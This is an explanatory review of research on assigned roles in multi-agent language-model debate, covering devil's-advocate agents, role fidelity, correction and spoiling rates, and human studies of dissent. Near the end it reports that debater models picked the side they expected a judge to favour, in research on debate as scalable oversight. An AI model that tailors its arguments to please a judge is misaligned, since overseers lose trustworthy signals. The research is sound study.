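# Assigned roles in multi-agent debate and critique: do they make AI answers more truthful?

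## What roles do agents get, and how could one tell truth-seeking from theatre?

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work on the same question. Each copy, called an agent, has its own instructions and its own turn to speak. It reads what the others wrote and may change its answer before the system settles on one. Designers often also give each agent a role (or persona), which is an instruction about who to be, which side to take or what to look for. For example, one agent might have to argue against the current answer, and another might have to respond as a cardiologist would.

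Assigning roles to agents borrows from courts, peer review and hospital case conferences, where people catch mistakes that others missed in their own work. This may or may not carry over to language models. A model told to disagree will usually do so, and a transcript full of objections looks much the same whether or not they improved the answer.

### One question, two agents

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the basic procedure that many later systems copy. In one example, two agents had to count the gems in a treasure chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent made an algebra mistake and answered 225. The second worked out that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and gave the correct total, 595. The program then pasted each agent's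 solution into the other's prompt and asked for an updated response. The first agent adopted the figure of 140 rubies but kept its own misreading of the emeralds, and answered 560. After one more exchange, it wrote that it agreed with the second agent on 595.

That last reply contains no new arithmetic. The agent may have followed the other agent's working, or it may have adopted the answer only because another agent held it. The second is conformity, which could spread a wrong number just as easily.

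Neither of those agents had a role. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) added three: an affirmative debater, a negative debater instructed to disagree with the affirmative side, and a judge that reads the arguments and decides the outcome. One test question asks how many turns a small circle makes when it rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius. Dividing the circumferences gives 3, which was the affirmative side's answer. The negative side pointed out that the trip around the big circle adds another turn, and the judge correctly chose 4. The negative side would have had the same instruction to disagree if the affirmative side had started with 4. An agent instructed to oppose the current answer, whether it is right or wrong, is called a devil's advocate.

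Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found three usual ways to end an exchange between agents: a majority vote among them, a ruling by a judge, or discussion until none of them objects, generally with a cap on the number of rounds.

### Debate, critique and independent ensembles

People use "debate" loosely for any arrangement with more than one agent. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies, limits the term to discussions in which at least two agents work on the same task and can present opposing arguments over several rounds. This definition excludes one-way feedback and a single agent reflecting on its own answer.

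Critique is one-way feedback: a critic looks for faults in a piece of work and has no rival answer to defend. The prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) gives the critic a narrow job: assume neither that the answer is right nor that it is wrong, flag an error only on finding a specific factual mistake or logical fallacy, ignore style, and do not produce a new answer. The judge's options also differ. In the debates of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge had to pick one of two answers fixed at the start, whereas under critique, as *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) describes it, the judge may reject both the answer and the criticism.

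In an independent ensemble, no agent reads another's output. The version that needs the least compute is self-consistency, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced. One model answers the same question several times, with chance variation producing different lines of reasoning, and the most common final answer is chosen. The rationale is that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on an answer more often than wrong ones do.

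Most debates also contain an ensemble. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) formalise the procedure in *Debate or Vote*. Each of N agents first answers a question. In each of T later rounds, every agent sees its own and its neighbours' previous answers and gives a new one. A vote then selects the most frequent answer. If T is zero, the procedure is a plain vote. So when a debating panel beats a single agent, some of the gain, possibly all of it, may come from asking the question several times.

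### Adversarial, expert and varied-perspective roles

Roles differ in what they fix in advance. An adversarial role fixes a position. For example, agents may act as prosecution and defence over whether a news item is fake, or a devil's advocate may argue against whatever answer has been proposed. Critics are also adversarial, although they can report that they found nothing wrong. An expert role fixes a background and leaves the conclusion open. Motger and colleagues give the example of PhishDebate, a system for spotting fraudulent websites in which separate agents inspect the page's code, address, content and branding. A varied-perspective role fixes only a way of thinking. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) casts one agent as a rigorous mathematician who defines every term and justifies every step, and another as an innovative problem solver who looks for patterns and shortcuts.

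Each kind of role could contribute something different. Assigning positions guarantees that some agent objects. Assigning an expert label is supposed to bring out knowledge, though the model itself is unchanged. Assigning different ways of thinking is supposed to keep the agents from making the same mistakes.

The 141 studies contain 151 distinct debate set-ups, and Motger and colleagues report that 53.6% of the set-ups give at least two agents distinct personas. This figure is best read as "about half", because the survey also reports that 53.6% assign no explicit persona. The two groups seem mutually exclusive, yet their shares add up to more than 100%. Bare stance labels such as "affirmative side" may account for the overlap. In 81.5% of the set-ups, all the agents run on the same model, so often only their instructions and chance make them differ.

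The popularity of personas is not evidence that they have an effect. Motger and colleagues point out that designers mostly introduce personas together with other features and seldom vary them alone.

### Better answers and better-informed judges

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes two purposes of debate that are often conflated. In answer generation, the agents work together, and success means that the group's final answer is right more often. In oversight, debate is meant to help a judge who could not check the answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is an example of oversight, with a proposer, a critic and a judge weaker than both.

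Evidence that debaters rarely change their answers counts against debate as a problem-solving method, but it is nearly irrelevant to debate as oversight. In problem-solving, the agents are supposed to improve their own answers, so a debater that never changes its position contributes nothing after its opening statement. In oversight, they are supposed to inform a judge, so both debaters can hold their positions to the end, and only the judge's view has to change. An experiment on oversight therefore has to compare the judge's decisions with and without the arguments.

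### Counting what gets corrected and what gets spoiled

A single piece of bookkeeping serves both purposes. Let a be the share of answers (or of the judge's decisions) that are right before the exchange. Let c be the correction rate, the share of initially wrong answers that the exchange turns right, and s the spoiling rate, the share of initially right answers that it turns wrong. Accuracy then changes by

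(1 − a)c − as

The left-hand term covers wrong answers that the exchange corrects, and the right-hand term covers right answers that it makes wrong. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) stresses that this is an exact accounting identity, not a theory of how models behave. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) earlier split self-correction into the same two abilities, keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones.

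A panel that corrects 40% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how many answers were right to begin with. If 600 of 1,000 answers start out right, the panel corrects 160 of the 400 wrong answers and spoils 30 of the right ones, so accuracy rises by 13 points. If 900 start out right, the panel, at the same rates, corrects 40 of the 100 wrong answers and spoils 45 of the right ones, so accuracy falls by half a point.

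The procedure breaks even at a = c/(c + s), here about 89%. To improve accuracy, c must exceed s multiplied by a/(1 − a). Reitich notes that this multiplier is 3 when 75% of the answers start out right and 19 when 95% do. At 95%, a spoiling rate above 1/19, a little over 5%, lowers accuracy even if the procedure corrects every mistake.

Measurements in three papers show the same pattern. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tracked single models revising their own answers. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) tracked panels of three copies of one model, scoring the majority answer before and after debate. *HCP-MAD* (2026) includes a breakdown for standard debate.

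| Case | Right at start | Correction rate | Spoiling rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B revising itself, school maths (Zhang) | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B revising itself, yes/no reading questions (Zhang) | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| GLM-4.6 panel, exam questions (Li and colleagues) | 76.0% | 10.4% | 3.9% | −0.5 |
| Standard debate, exam questions (*HCP-MAD*) | 81.7% | 33.3% | 18.2% | −8.7 |

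The two Llama models correct the same share of their mistakes. The smaller one changes right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the rate of the larger one, but still has a large net gain because it had so few right answers to begin with. GLM-4.6 corrects five answers and spoils six in 200 questions, too small a difference to count as a real loss. The last row calls for some caution because *HCP-MAD* proposes a competing procedure and uses standard debate as the baseline to beat.

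The worked example probably overstates how many of their errors strong models correct. It holds the correction rate at 40% as starting accuracy rises, but there is some reason to expect the rate to fall. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) classified 62% of GPT-3.5's errors as calculation slips, against 22% for the stronger DeepSeek model, whose other errors were more often in how it set up the problem. Slips are easy to catch on a second look, so a model that makes fewer of them may correct a smaller share of its errors. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, based on a small set of models that are no longer current.

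Before-and-after scores alone do not show how often review corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Reitich works through an older result in which GPT-4, asked to review its own answers to 200 maths problems, went from 191 right to 183. That drop could reflect no corrections and 8 spoiled answers, or 9 corrections and 17 spoiled ones. Telling these apart requires a record of each answer before and after review. For discussion between agents, using one agent's answer as the starting point credits the discussion with the benefit of voting, while using the majority answer from the opening round excludes that benefit.

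The method also needs an answer key. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) describes agents that lose facts and viewpoints they started with as they converge, and a score on the final answer cannot show that loss.

### Signs of theatre

Disagreement is performative when agents express it in writing but it changes neither their answers nor the accuracy of the result. Qian had panels discuss opinion questions under friendly or hostile instructions. Depending on the panel, agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet agents ended with the option they had started with in more than 90% of comparisons. Opinion questions have no right answer, so these results can't show whether accuracy changed, but they show that agents' tone can change greatly while their positions mostly stay the same.

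An agent can also fail to play its assigned role. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), where agents with assigned personas drafted a constitution, an adversary called the Hegemon was plainly visible in the debate but absent from the finished text. Two of the six model families did not keep up the adversarial persona at all. They lacked role fidelity, the degree to which an agent's text takes the stance its role prescribes. An experiment has not really tested a role if the agents don't keep to it.

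Changing answers during debate is not necessarily a good sign. Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, 0.71 and 0.73, but the Llama panels lost 8.5% of their initially correct majorities and the Sonnet panels 2.2%. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) reports that under standard debate an agent with the right answer was more likely to abandon it than an agent with a wrong answer was to correct it. Whether accuracy fell as a result depends on how many agents were right to begin with. Telling agents to care about the truth does not seem to help either. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tried promising them a payoff for correct answers and found no significant drop in changes from right to wrong.

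Counting only the right answers that debate overturns is also misleading. When Li and colleagues replayed their debates with every panel's answer fixed at its opening majority, they saved 251 right answers but lost 804 corrections. Debate therefore helped these panels on balance, and they had no special roles.

Even a real gain from debate may come from repeated sampling rather than from the roles or the discussion. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran three agents for three rounds, nine answers in all, and compared them with a vote over nine independent answers. Averaged over 23 small models and four tasks, a single agent got 80.4% right, the debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Debaters with contrasting personas got 81.9%, which is 1.5 points above the single agent but 2.9 points below the vote. Some of those personas were outlandish (one was a Zen master speaking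 in koans), and larger models may cope with them better.

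## Does it matter whether the dissenter believes its case?

People appointed devil's advocates long before designers of AI systems did, and psychologists have compared them with dissenters who believe their own case. The Catholic Church created the original post of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against each candidate for sainthood. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts that the Church abolished the post in 1983. When the Church later considered Mother Teresa, it invited one of her fiercest real critics, the writer Christopher Hitchens, to argue against her. Nemeth suspects that his attack led to better scrutiny of the evidence, and she prefers real critics because of two experiments of her own.

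### Appointed and sincere dissenters in human groups

In the first experiment, the dissenter's arguments stayed the same and only the reason for making them varied. Four people sat at one table, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing among eight bands that rose in steps of $75,000 to "over $525,000". Everyone began below $150,000, as Nemeth had expected from pilot testing. Unknown to the participants, the researchers had written all the messages in advance. Each participant saw two colleagues agree with her. The third, depending on the condition, also agreed, argued for high compensation out of conviction, or made the identical arguments after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

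Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides and had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments. Those who had faced the devil's advocate wrote more points in favour of the position they already held. The devil's advocate seems to have given them practice in defending that position.

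One possible reason was that nobody knew what the devil's advocate really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, using groups that discussed a management problem over eight rounds. An accomplice of the researchers typed dissenting comments from a script. In three conditions she played devil's advocate, and the others either did not know her real opinion, knew she disagreed with her argument, or knew she agreed with it. In a fourth, she dissented without playing that role. The participants then proposed as many solutions to the problem as they could.

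The three versions of the devil's advocate did not differ in the number or quality of the solutions that followed. Sincere dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of them, including the version in which everyone knew the devil's advocate believed her own case. That version differed from sincere dissent only in that the experimenter had asked her to play the role. Nemeth argues that people respond differently to someone playing a role because they see no courage in it and have little reason to engage with her when no argument could change her position.

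Both "sincere" dissenters also read from a script. The experiments therefore varied only whether listeners thought the dissenter was sincere, and their design excluded any effect of belief on the arguments themselves. They also counted thoughts and solutions to problems that had no right answer, so they cannot show how often dissent corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one. More original thinking may well lead to better decisions, but the experiments did not test this.

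*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, studied real disagreements. The researchers asked 201 employees and managers which of several alternatives they favoured, then formed groups of three whose members either all favoured the same alternative or were split. Some groups of each kind also used the devil's advocate technique. The researchers measured how much each group sought information that supported its favourite, a form of confirmation bias. A real split did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did. Confidence explained an important part of the effect, presumably because a divided group is less sure of its choice and so has more reason to look at the evidence against it.

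Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), reviewing their research on groups of two to seven people, concluded that contrived dissent reduces confirmation bias, but less than genuine dissent does. In Nemeth's first experiment, by contrast, the devil's advocate strengthened people's attachment to their own view.

None of these studies scored decisions as right or wrong, but *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) did. In that study, 135 groups of three each chose among four job candidates. Each member knew different facts, and the best choice became apparent only when the group put those facts together. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same inferior candidate did badly. Groups that started out divided did better, even when none of their members had initially favoured the best candidate. Dissenters helped even when they were wrong,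 probably because a divided group has to discuss its reasons, which brings out more of the facts.

A devil's advocate should also help here, at least if she is told to disclose any contrary facts she knows. Business Standard's *Book Extract*, from a book on contrarian teams, makes this argument but does not strongly recommend the practice, because research on it in small groups gives mixed support.

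Appointed critics have had better results in research on management decisions. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis favoured them. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, sums up more than 20 years of work on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, a related technique in which the critic must also propose an alternative. Both techniques improved group performance more than relying on expert advice without any conflict.

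This is compatible with the experiments on sincere dissent, which made a different comparison. Schwenk compared appointed critics with no critic, while Nemeth and Schulz-Hardt compared them with people who really disagreed. An appointed critic can be better than no critic and worse than a sincere one. If a manager's team already agrees, or an AI system's agents all give the same answer, there is no sincere dissenter to call on.

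Sincere disagreement is not always good for an organisation either. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* combines data from 78 articles on top managers who disagree over their firm's strategy, and rejects the idea that such dissent leads to positive outcomes. Part of the reason for the difference may be that executives, unlike people in a short experiment, have to keep working together after the argument.

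Assigned dissent can also come close to authentic dissent if the work is serious enough. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes investors who, after deciding to buy a stock, spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and then defend the memo under questioning. She likens this to a clone of authentic dissent. If she is right, assigned opposition can be useful, but it takes more than a few contrary remarks in a meeting.

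The role also affects the person who plays it. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, cite earlier findings that appointed devil's advocates struggle to argue what they do not believe, which can make their objections superficial, and that colleagues may come to dislike them. Nemeth's scripts had removed the first of these problems. Arguing a side can also change what the advocate thinks. *Devil's advocate or advocate of oneself* (2001) found that people who argued against their own opinion persuaded themselves more when the position they defended had minority rather than majority support.

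When a machine plays devil's advocate, no group member faces the social consequences of dissenting. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, added a devil's advocate based on the language model GPT-4o to the online discussions of 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior member. It raised counterarguments about every eight messages. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction rose from 5.10 to 5.55 for the process and from 5.31 to 5.89 for the outcome. Participants did not feel significantly safer about speaking up. Their tasks included choosing whom to promote, and their ratings don't show that they chose better.

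### Do language models keep an assigned stance?

An AI agent has no colleagues to alienate and shows no courage by dissenting. The closest thing it has to a sincere opinion is the answer its model gives without an assigned role. In the treasure-chest problem, the agent that answered 595 disagreed sincerely in this sense because its own working led it there, whereas a negative debater disagrees because it was prompted to. The next section covers whether other agents respond differently to these two kinds of dissent. A prior question is whether an agent will argue an assigned side at all when its model would otherwise say something else.

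Dietrich (2026), in *When Roles Fail*, measured this in TRUST, a system that grades political statements. Three advocates assess each statement. The critical one looks for weaknesses, the balanced one takes no side, and the charitable one gives the speaker the benefit of the doubt. Each advocate scores the statement's factual argument, respect for opponents and emotional appeal from −2 to +2. A rule-based supervisor then combines the scores into a grade from A to E. If the advocates' scores are far enough apart, the system runs a second round of deliberation.

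Dietrich used 30 English and 30 German statements. Some made claims about the effects of policy, such as that the death penalty deters violent crime. Others concerned contested evidence or ideologically charged positions. Gemini 2.5 Flash fact-checked each statement five times, and Mistral Large merged the results, keeping points that appeared in at least two of the five checks. The advocates received this merged report. Mistral Large then classified each advocate's text as an attempt to legitimise the statement, an attempt to delegitimise it, or neither. Dietrich measured role fidelity as the share of texts whose classification matched the assigned role.

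With the system's standard prompt, each role produced 150 texts on the English statements, five per statement. The critical advocate (Gemini 2.5 Flash) kept its role in 80% of its texts, the balanced advocate (GPT-5.2) in 89%, and the charitable advocate (Claude Sonnet 4.6) in 10%. Of the 135 texts in which the charitable advocate lapsed, 69 were critical and 66 were balanced.

The charitable advocate's prompt called for generosity in borderline cases, but it also contained the rule that "the fact-check ALWAYS takes precedence". An advocate that criticised a refuted statement was arguably following its instructions, so the 10% isn't clear evidence that the model ignored its role.

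Dietrich therefore wrote a second prompt, telling the charitable advocate to look for a valid core, an understandable intention or a legitimate context even where the fact-check contradicted the statement, but still to acknowledge the contradiction in its factual score. Claude's fidelity rose to 39%, and Mistral Large reached 67% with the same role and prompt. Dietrich also tested Gemini separately as the critical advocate. The table shows how often each model kept its role, by the factual score it gave the statement. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages, and a second breakdown for Claude in the paper differs by a few texts.

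| Factual score given by the advocate | Claude, charitable | Mistral, charitable | Gemini, critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 (verified) | no cases | no cases | 0 of 22 |
| +1 (largely plausible) | 40 of 40 | 54 of 57 | 0 of 32 |
| 0 (opinion or unverifiable) | 18 of 35 | 32 of 55 | 0 of 2 |
| −1 (selectively distorted) | 0 of 75 | 10 of 32 | 56 of 72 |
| −2 (lowest score) | no cases | no cases | 22 of 22 |

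Claude was charitable every time it rated a statement plausible, 51% of the time when it rated the statement unverifiable, and never when it judged that the facts contradicted the statement. Gemini criticised most of the statements it rated as distorted and none that it rated as sound. All 54 of its texts on statements with a positive score were charitable. Dietrich calls this epistemic role override, meaning that the model's assessment of the facts takes precedence over its assigned role.

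Dietrich also sees a deeper asymmetry, which he compares to Karl Popper's principle that one counterexample can refute a general claim while no number of confirmations can prove it. He argues this because, at a score of −1, the charitable role survives in 0% of cases and the critical role in 78%. But the statement is false at −1, so the facts favour the critic. A fair comparison would give the critic a true statement, and the critical role then also survives in 0% of cases.

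The table's factual scores are a weakness because they come from the advocates themselves. Claude gave −1 to half of its English cases and Mistral to 32 of 144, although both had the same statements and fact-checks. A model that reads a statement generously will probably score it higher and also write about it more favorably, which could explain some of the close relation between score and stance.

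The measurement has other limits. Dietrich is the study's only author and also built the system. Mistral Large classified all the texts, including those it wrote as the charitable advocate, so its lead over Claude depends partly on how it classified its own texts. The study had no independent human labels to distinguish an advocate's lapse from a classifier's mistake. The 150 texts cover only 30 statements, so they are not independent observations, and the reported significance tests are too optimistic. The German results give Mistral's lead some support, since its fidelity was 68% and Claude's was 48% with the same fact-checker. The claim that no prompt could remove the effect goes too far, because Dietrich compared only two prompts and Mistral stayed charitable in 31% of the English cases that it scored −1 and 17% of the German ones.

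### Is an agent that drops its role doing something wrong?

If the aim is a true verdict, there is a good case for letting a model abandon its assigned side when the evidence contradicts it. A charitable advocate that excused every false claim would give the supervisor misleading scores, and so would a critic that attacked every true one. People would credit a human adviser with honesty for refusing to defend a refuted claim. When the models did abandon their assigned side, they mostly moved to the one they thought the evidence supported. Dietrich's figures imply that Claude switched to the critical side in 57 texts under the second prompt, all about statements it had scored as distorted.

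However, the second prompt asked for whatever was valid or understandable in a position, together with an honest factual score, not for a defence of falsehoods. An advocate can report that a claim about jobs is wrong and still explain what worries the people who make it. When Claude wrote a critical assessment instead, it left this information out.

Claude's lapses may also have tracked the truth less closely than the first reading requires. Its fidelity was 18% on the ideologically charged English statements, compared with 48% and 50% in the two more empirical categories. One of these charged statements is that cutting federal funds to cities that limit cooperation with immigration enforcement is a legitimate policy tool, which no fact-check can settle. Dietrich suspects that Claude has stronger built-in views on such topics.

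The choice of fact-checker mattered too. When Perplexity replaced Gemini as fact-checker for the same German statements, Claude's fidelity fell from 48% to 33%. Perplexity listed an average of 2.5 contradictions per statement, compared with Gemini's 1.3. So the advocate was following the fact-checker's report, which could be wrong and which all three advocates read. If an error in the report turns the charitable advocate into a second critic, the system loses the only participant assigned to look for the other side.

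The supervisor makes this worse because it weighs the three scores as though they came from three viewpoints. Two critical assessments then look like independent agreement, and the narrower spread of scores makes a second round less likely. Mistral's lapses do less harm here, because 33 of the 48 on the English statements were balanced and the other 15 were critical. Dietrich regards a switch to the opposite position as more harmful than a switch to a balanced one, which seems right for this design.

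Dietrich measured fidelity and had no correct grades to compare TRUST's with, so it is unknown whether the lapses made the grades better or worse. For a designer, how much lapses matter depends on how the system uses the advocates' output. If a judge reads the arguments, an advocate can openly drop a hopeless case with little loss, but a program that averages the scores needs a record of which roles the agents actually played.

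### An adversary that agreed with everyone

In *Can AI agents make law?*, an adversary called the Hegemon took part in half of the 40 sessions and had three texts on authoritarian constitutionalism to draw on. With Mistral Small and Elephant Alpha, the two models that failed to keep up the persona, the Hegemon voted for every provision every time. A conflict with the facts cannot explain this failure, because a rule about how a society should be governed is not true or false in the way a factual claim is.

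Every agent drafted its opening proposals before seeing anyone else's, and those of these two Hegemons were already indistinguishable from cooperative ones. Conformity to the other agents therefore can't explain why the role failed, and "sycophancy", the study's term for the behaviour, is a loose fit. A more likely cause is that the models' usual agreeableness was stronger than the persona description.

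How well a model keeps to one role is also a poor guide to how well it will keep to another. In Dietrich's study, a Mistral model kept to the charitable role better than Claude did, but a smaller Mistral model could not sustain a hostile role here.

Even an adversary that stays in role may have no effect. On Z-AI's model, the Hegemon voted against 94% of provisions, so it would have passed a check of role fidelity. But the mix of themes in the constitutions was statistically the same with a Hegemon as without one, whether or not the model kept up the persona. Under majority rule, the Hegemon's one vote in six could not defeat a provision, and a neutral secretary wrote the text.

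### Arguing for the side a model already holds

Nemeth's scripts left open whether sincere advocates make a better case. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested a similar question by identifying language models' positions before making them argue. They began with 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue with a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. Each of four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered every question five times, and the researchers counted its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model became inconsistent, leaving 145.

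"Belief" here means a stable answer and doesn't imply that the model feels conviction. Carro and colleagues call the method relatively weak, but it does separate the answer a model gives when asked from the one it gives when assigned a side.

In the main debates, two models each had three turns of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided which side was right. Every pair of models debated every question twice, exchanging sides, and the judge also saw the arguments in both orders. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to rank players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

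1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so that equal ratings mean an even chance and a lead of 100 points means about 64%. The overall ratings ran from +110.7 for o3 to −88.3 for Gemini. The researchers then rated each model as two separate players, one arguing for its belief and one arguing against it. All four had a higher rating when they argued for what they believed.

Another judge, GPT-5-chat, then compared the arguments themselves. For each model and question, it received one argument for the side the model believed and one for the opposite side, without being told which was which. It chose which was more relevant, which was clearer and which was better supported by evidence. On all three criteria, it more often chose the argument that went against the model's belief. Those arguments were also somewhat more likely to attack the opponent.

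So the models won more debates with arguments that another judge rated lower. This can happen because the two judges had different tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku read a whole exchange and decided which position was right, while GPT-5-chat compared single passages and decided which was better made. If the side a model believes is usually easier to defend, the model can win from that side with plainer arguments. On the harder side, it may give more evidence and attack harder, and so write better passages, but still lose the debate.

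Carro and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on how people lie. Lying takes mental effort and tends to produce longer, more elaborate stories, which a reader might see as higher quality. They add that this may not apply to AI systems. The explanation based on easier and harder sides doesn't need this analogy, and some of their other results fit it. Across the 24 rulings on each question, the judge chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average, regardless of which models were arguing. The debaters also seem to have had much the same beliefs. For instance, they consistently put obeying the law above keeping a promise. If the judge shared those beliefs, a debater arguing for its own belief was often arguing for the side the judge already favoured.

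Having the models swap sides makes the comparison between them fair, but it does not separate the effect of belief from the effect of arguing the popular side. Both models do better on the popular side, which is also the side they both believe. A cleaner test would use questions on which two models hold opposite beliefs and have each model argue both sides. Any remaining advantage for the believer would then have to come from belief.

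Carro and colleagues see their result as support for a central assumption of debate as an oversight method, that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. The evidence for this is thin. Models also won more often with the side they believed when they argued to the judge alone, a setup called consultancy. They had no opponent to refute them, so refutation cannot explain that advantage. When models could choose a side, they often abandoned the one they believed for one they expected the judge to like, which is a problem for oversight protocols that let debaters choose what to defend.

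A model that judges a debate on clarity and evidence could favour an agent assigned to argue against the answer that agent would otherwise give. Asking the judge which side is right avoids that bias, but the ruling may then depend on the answer the judge would have given before the debate.

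## Does assigned disagreement change anyone's answer?

Many panels have no judge to persuade, so an agent assigned to disagree can improve the result mainly by getting other agents to change their answers. Qian measured how often this happens on matters of opinion. Other researchers have studied factual questions, where agents often give up correct answers.

### Hostile replies and unchanged answers

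Qian took 50 questions from cross-national surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl and whether sanctions on Russia should increase. Groups of two or three agents debated each question. In the same-model groups, every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The same-family groups combined three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), and the mixed-family groups combined Terra with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling.

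Each member first chose an option on its own and wrote a paragraph defending it. The members then answered one another for four turns in pairs and five in groups of three. On each turn, the program gave the speaker a friendly instruction to look for common ground, a hostile instruction to stress-test every position, or no instruction about tone. The speaker wrote a reply, reported how much it agreed with the message it was answering, and gave its current option and reasons. The other members saw only the reply.

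Qian therefore had five measurements of the same debates: the agreement members reported, the agreement another model found in their text, whether members switched options between turns, how strongly they supported their own positions, and the difference between their first and last answers. The table gives some of the results for pairs.

| Pair | "Strongly agree", friendly | "Strongly agree", hostile | "Leaning disagree", hostile | Turns with a switch of option |
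|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 92.3% | 16.7% | 12.0% | 4.1% |
| Same family | 81.0% | 19.3% | 23.0% | 5.2% |
| Mixed family | 70.7% | 9.7% | 43.7% | 4.8% |

Groups of three gave much the same results. With no instruction about tone, members strongly agreed in 64.7–92.4% of replies, depending on the group, so these models mostly agree by default. Even the hostile instruction seldom produced outright rejection, and members reported strong disagreement in only 9 of 7,797 replies. Pairs that mixed model families had more quarrelsome debates, but their members switched options about as rarely as those in the other pairs.

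The replies expressed disagreement in their text as well as in their labels. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which saw neither the labels nor the tone instructions, rated sampled replies the same way as the members who wrote them in 81.8–92.2% of cases. But members ended with the option they had started with in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons.

For Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, Qian could also read the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. Once a member stated its choice, it remained nearly certain of it on average, even after another member disagreed, though its support for its own reasoning was sometimes weaker. Qian asked members to rate their earlier position after reading either the other member's objection or neutral filler of about the same length. Compared with the filler, the objection lowered Qwen's most likely rating from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 comparisons, while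 Inkling's stayed at "completely agree" in 44 of 52.

This looks like performative disagreement, but opinion questions can't settle whether it is. A member that keeps its view on such a question isn't making an error, and it may have considered the objection and found it weak.

Many members also had no reason to switch, because the other member already had the same answer. On the university question, Terra and Inkling both started at "completely disagree". Under a hostile instruction, Terra attacked two of Inkling's reasons, including the claim that university is a fundamental right, but still reported strong agreement with Inkling's message. Inkling conceded the point about rights, and neither changed its answer.

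The 4–5% figure therefore understates how often members switch options when someone actually opposes them. Qian's breakdown by agreement label implies that they switched after roughly one in five disagreeing replies in same-model and same-family pairs, and after about one in nine in mixed-family pairs. In nearly all of these switches, the member openly conceded. When a member reported strong agreement with an objection, it switched every time in same-model and same-family pairs, and in 11 of 20 cases in mixed-family pairs.

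In one of those 11 cases, Terra had answered that homosexuality is "not a moral issue". Inkling replied that survey readers might take this as an evasion and that "morally acceptable" rejected condemnation more directly. Terra agreed and switched to "morally acceptable". It had changed its reading of the options but not its moral view, which suggests that some of the switches were not changes of opinion.

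### Opposition by private instruction

In the main experiment, members could choose how much to disagree. Qian removed that choice in a further experiment with the mixed-family pairs. The program reran 300 exchanges from a chosen turn and instructed one member, the challenger, to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering. The other member, the recipient, did not see this instruction and replied as usual.

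All the challengers disagreed as instructed, 26.7% of them strongly, whereas 52.3% had strongly agreed in the original exchanges. The recipients then disagreed more too. Their "leaning disagree" replies rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, and their "strongly agree" replies fell from 50.0% to 6.3%. But they changed options only slightly more often, in 7.7% of cases compared with 6.4% in the original exchanges, a difference of about four recipients in 300.

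Agents may respond differently to assigned and sincere dissent. Mixed-family members switched after about 11% of disagreeing replies when the challenger had no private order to oppose, and after 7.7% when it did. Experiments on human groups found a difference in the same direction, but the explanation here must be different, because the recipients could not know that the challenger was following orders. The challengers may have made weaker arguments for conclusions they would not otherwise have chosen. Alternatively, spontaneous disagreement may be more common on questions with two defensible answers, where members would switch more often anyway. An experiment that used the same questions and positions for both kinds of dissent could separate these explanations.

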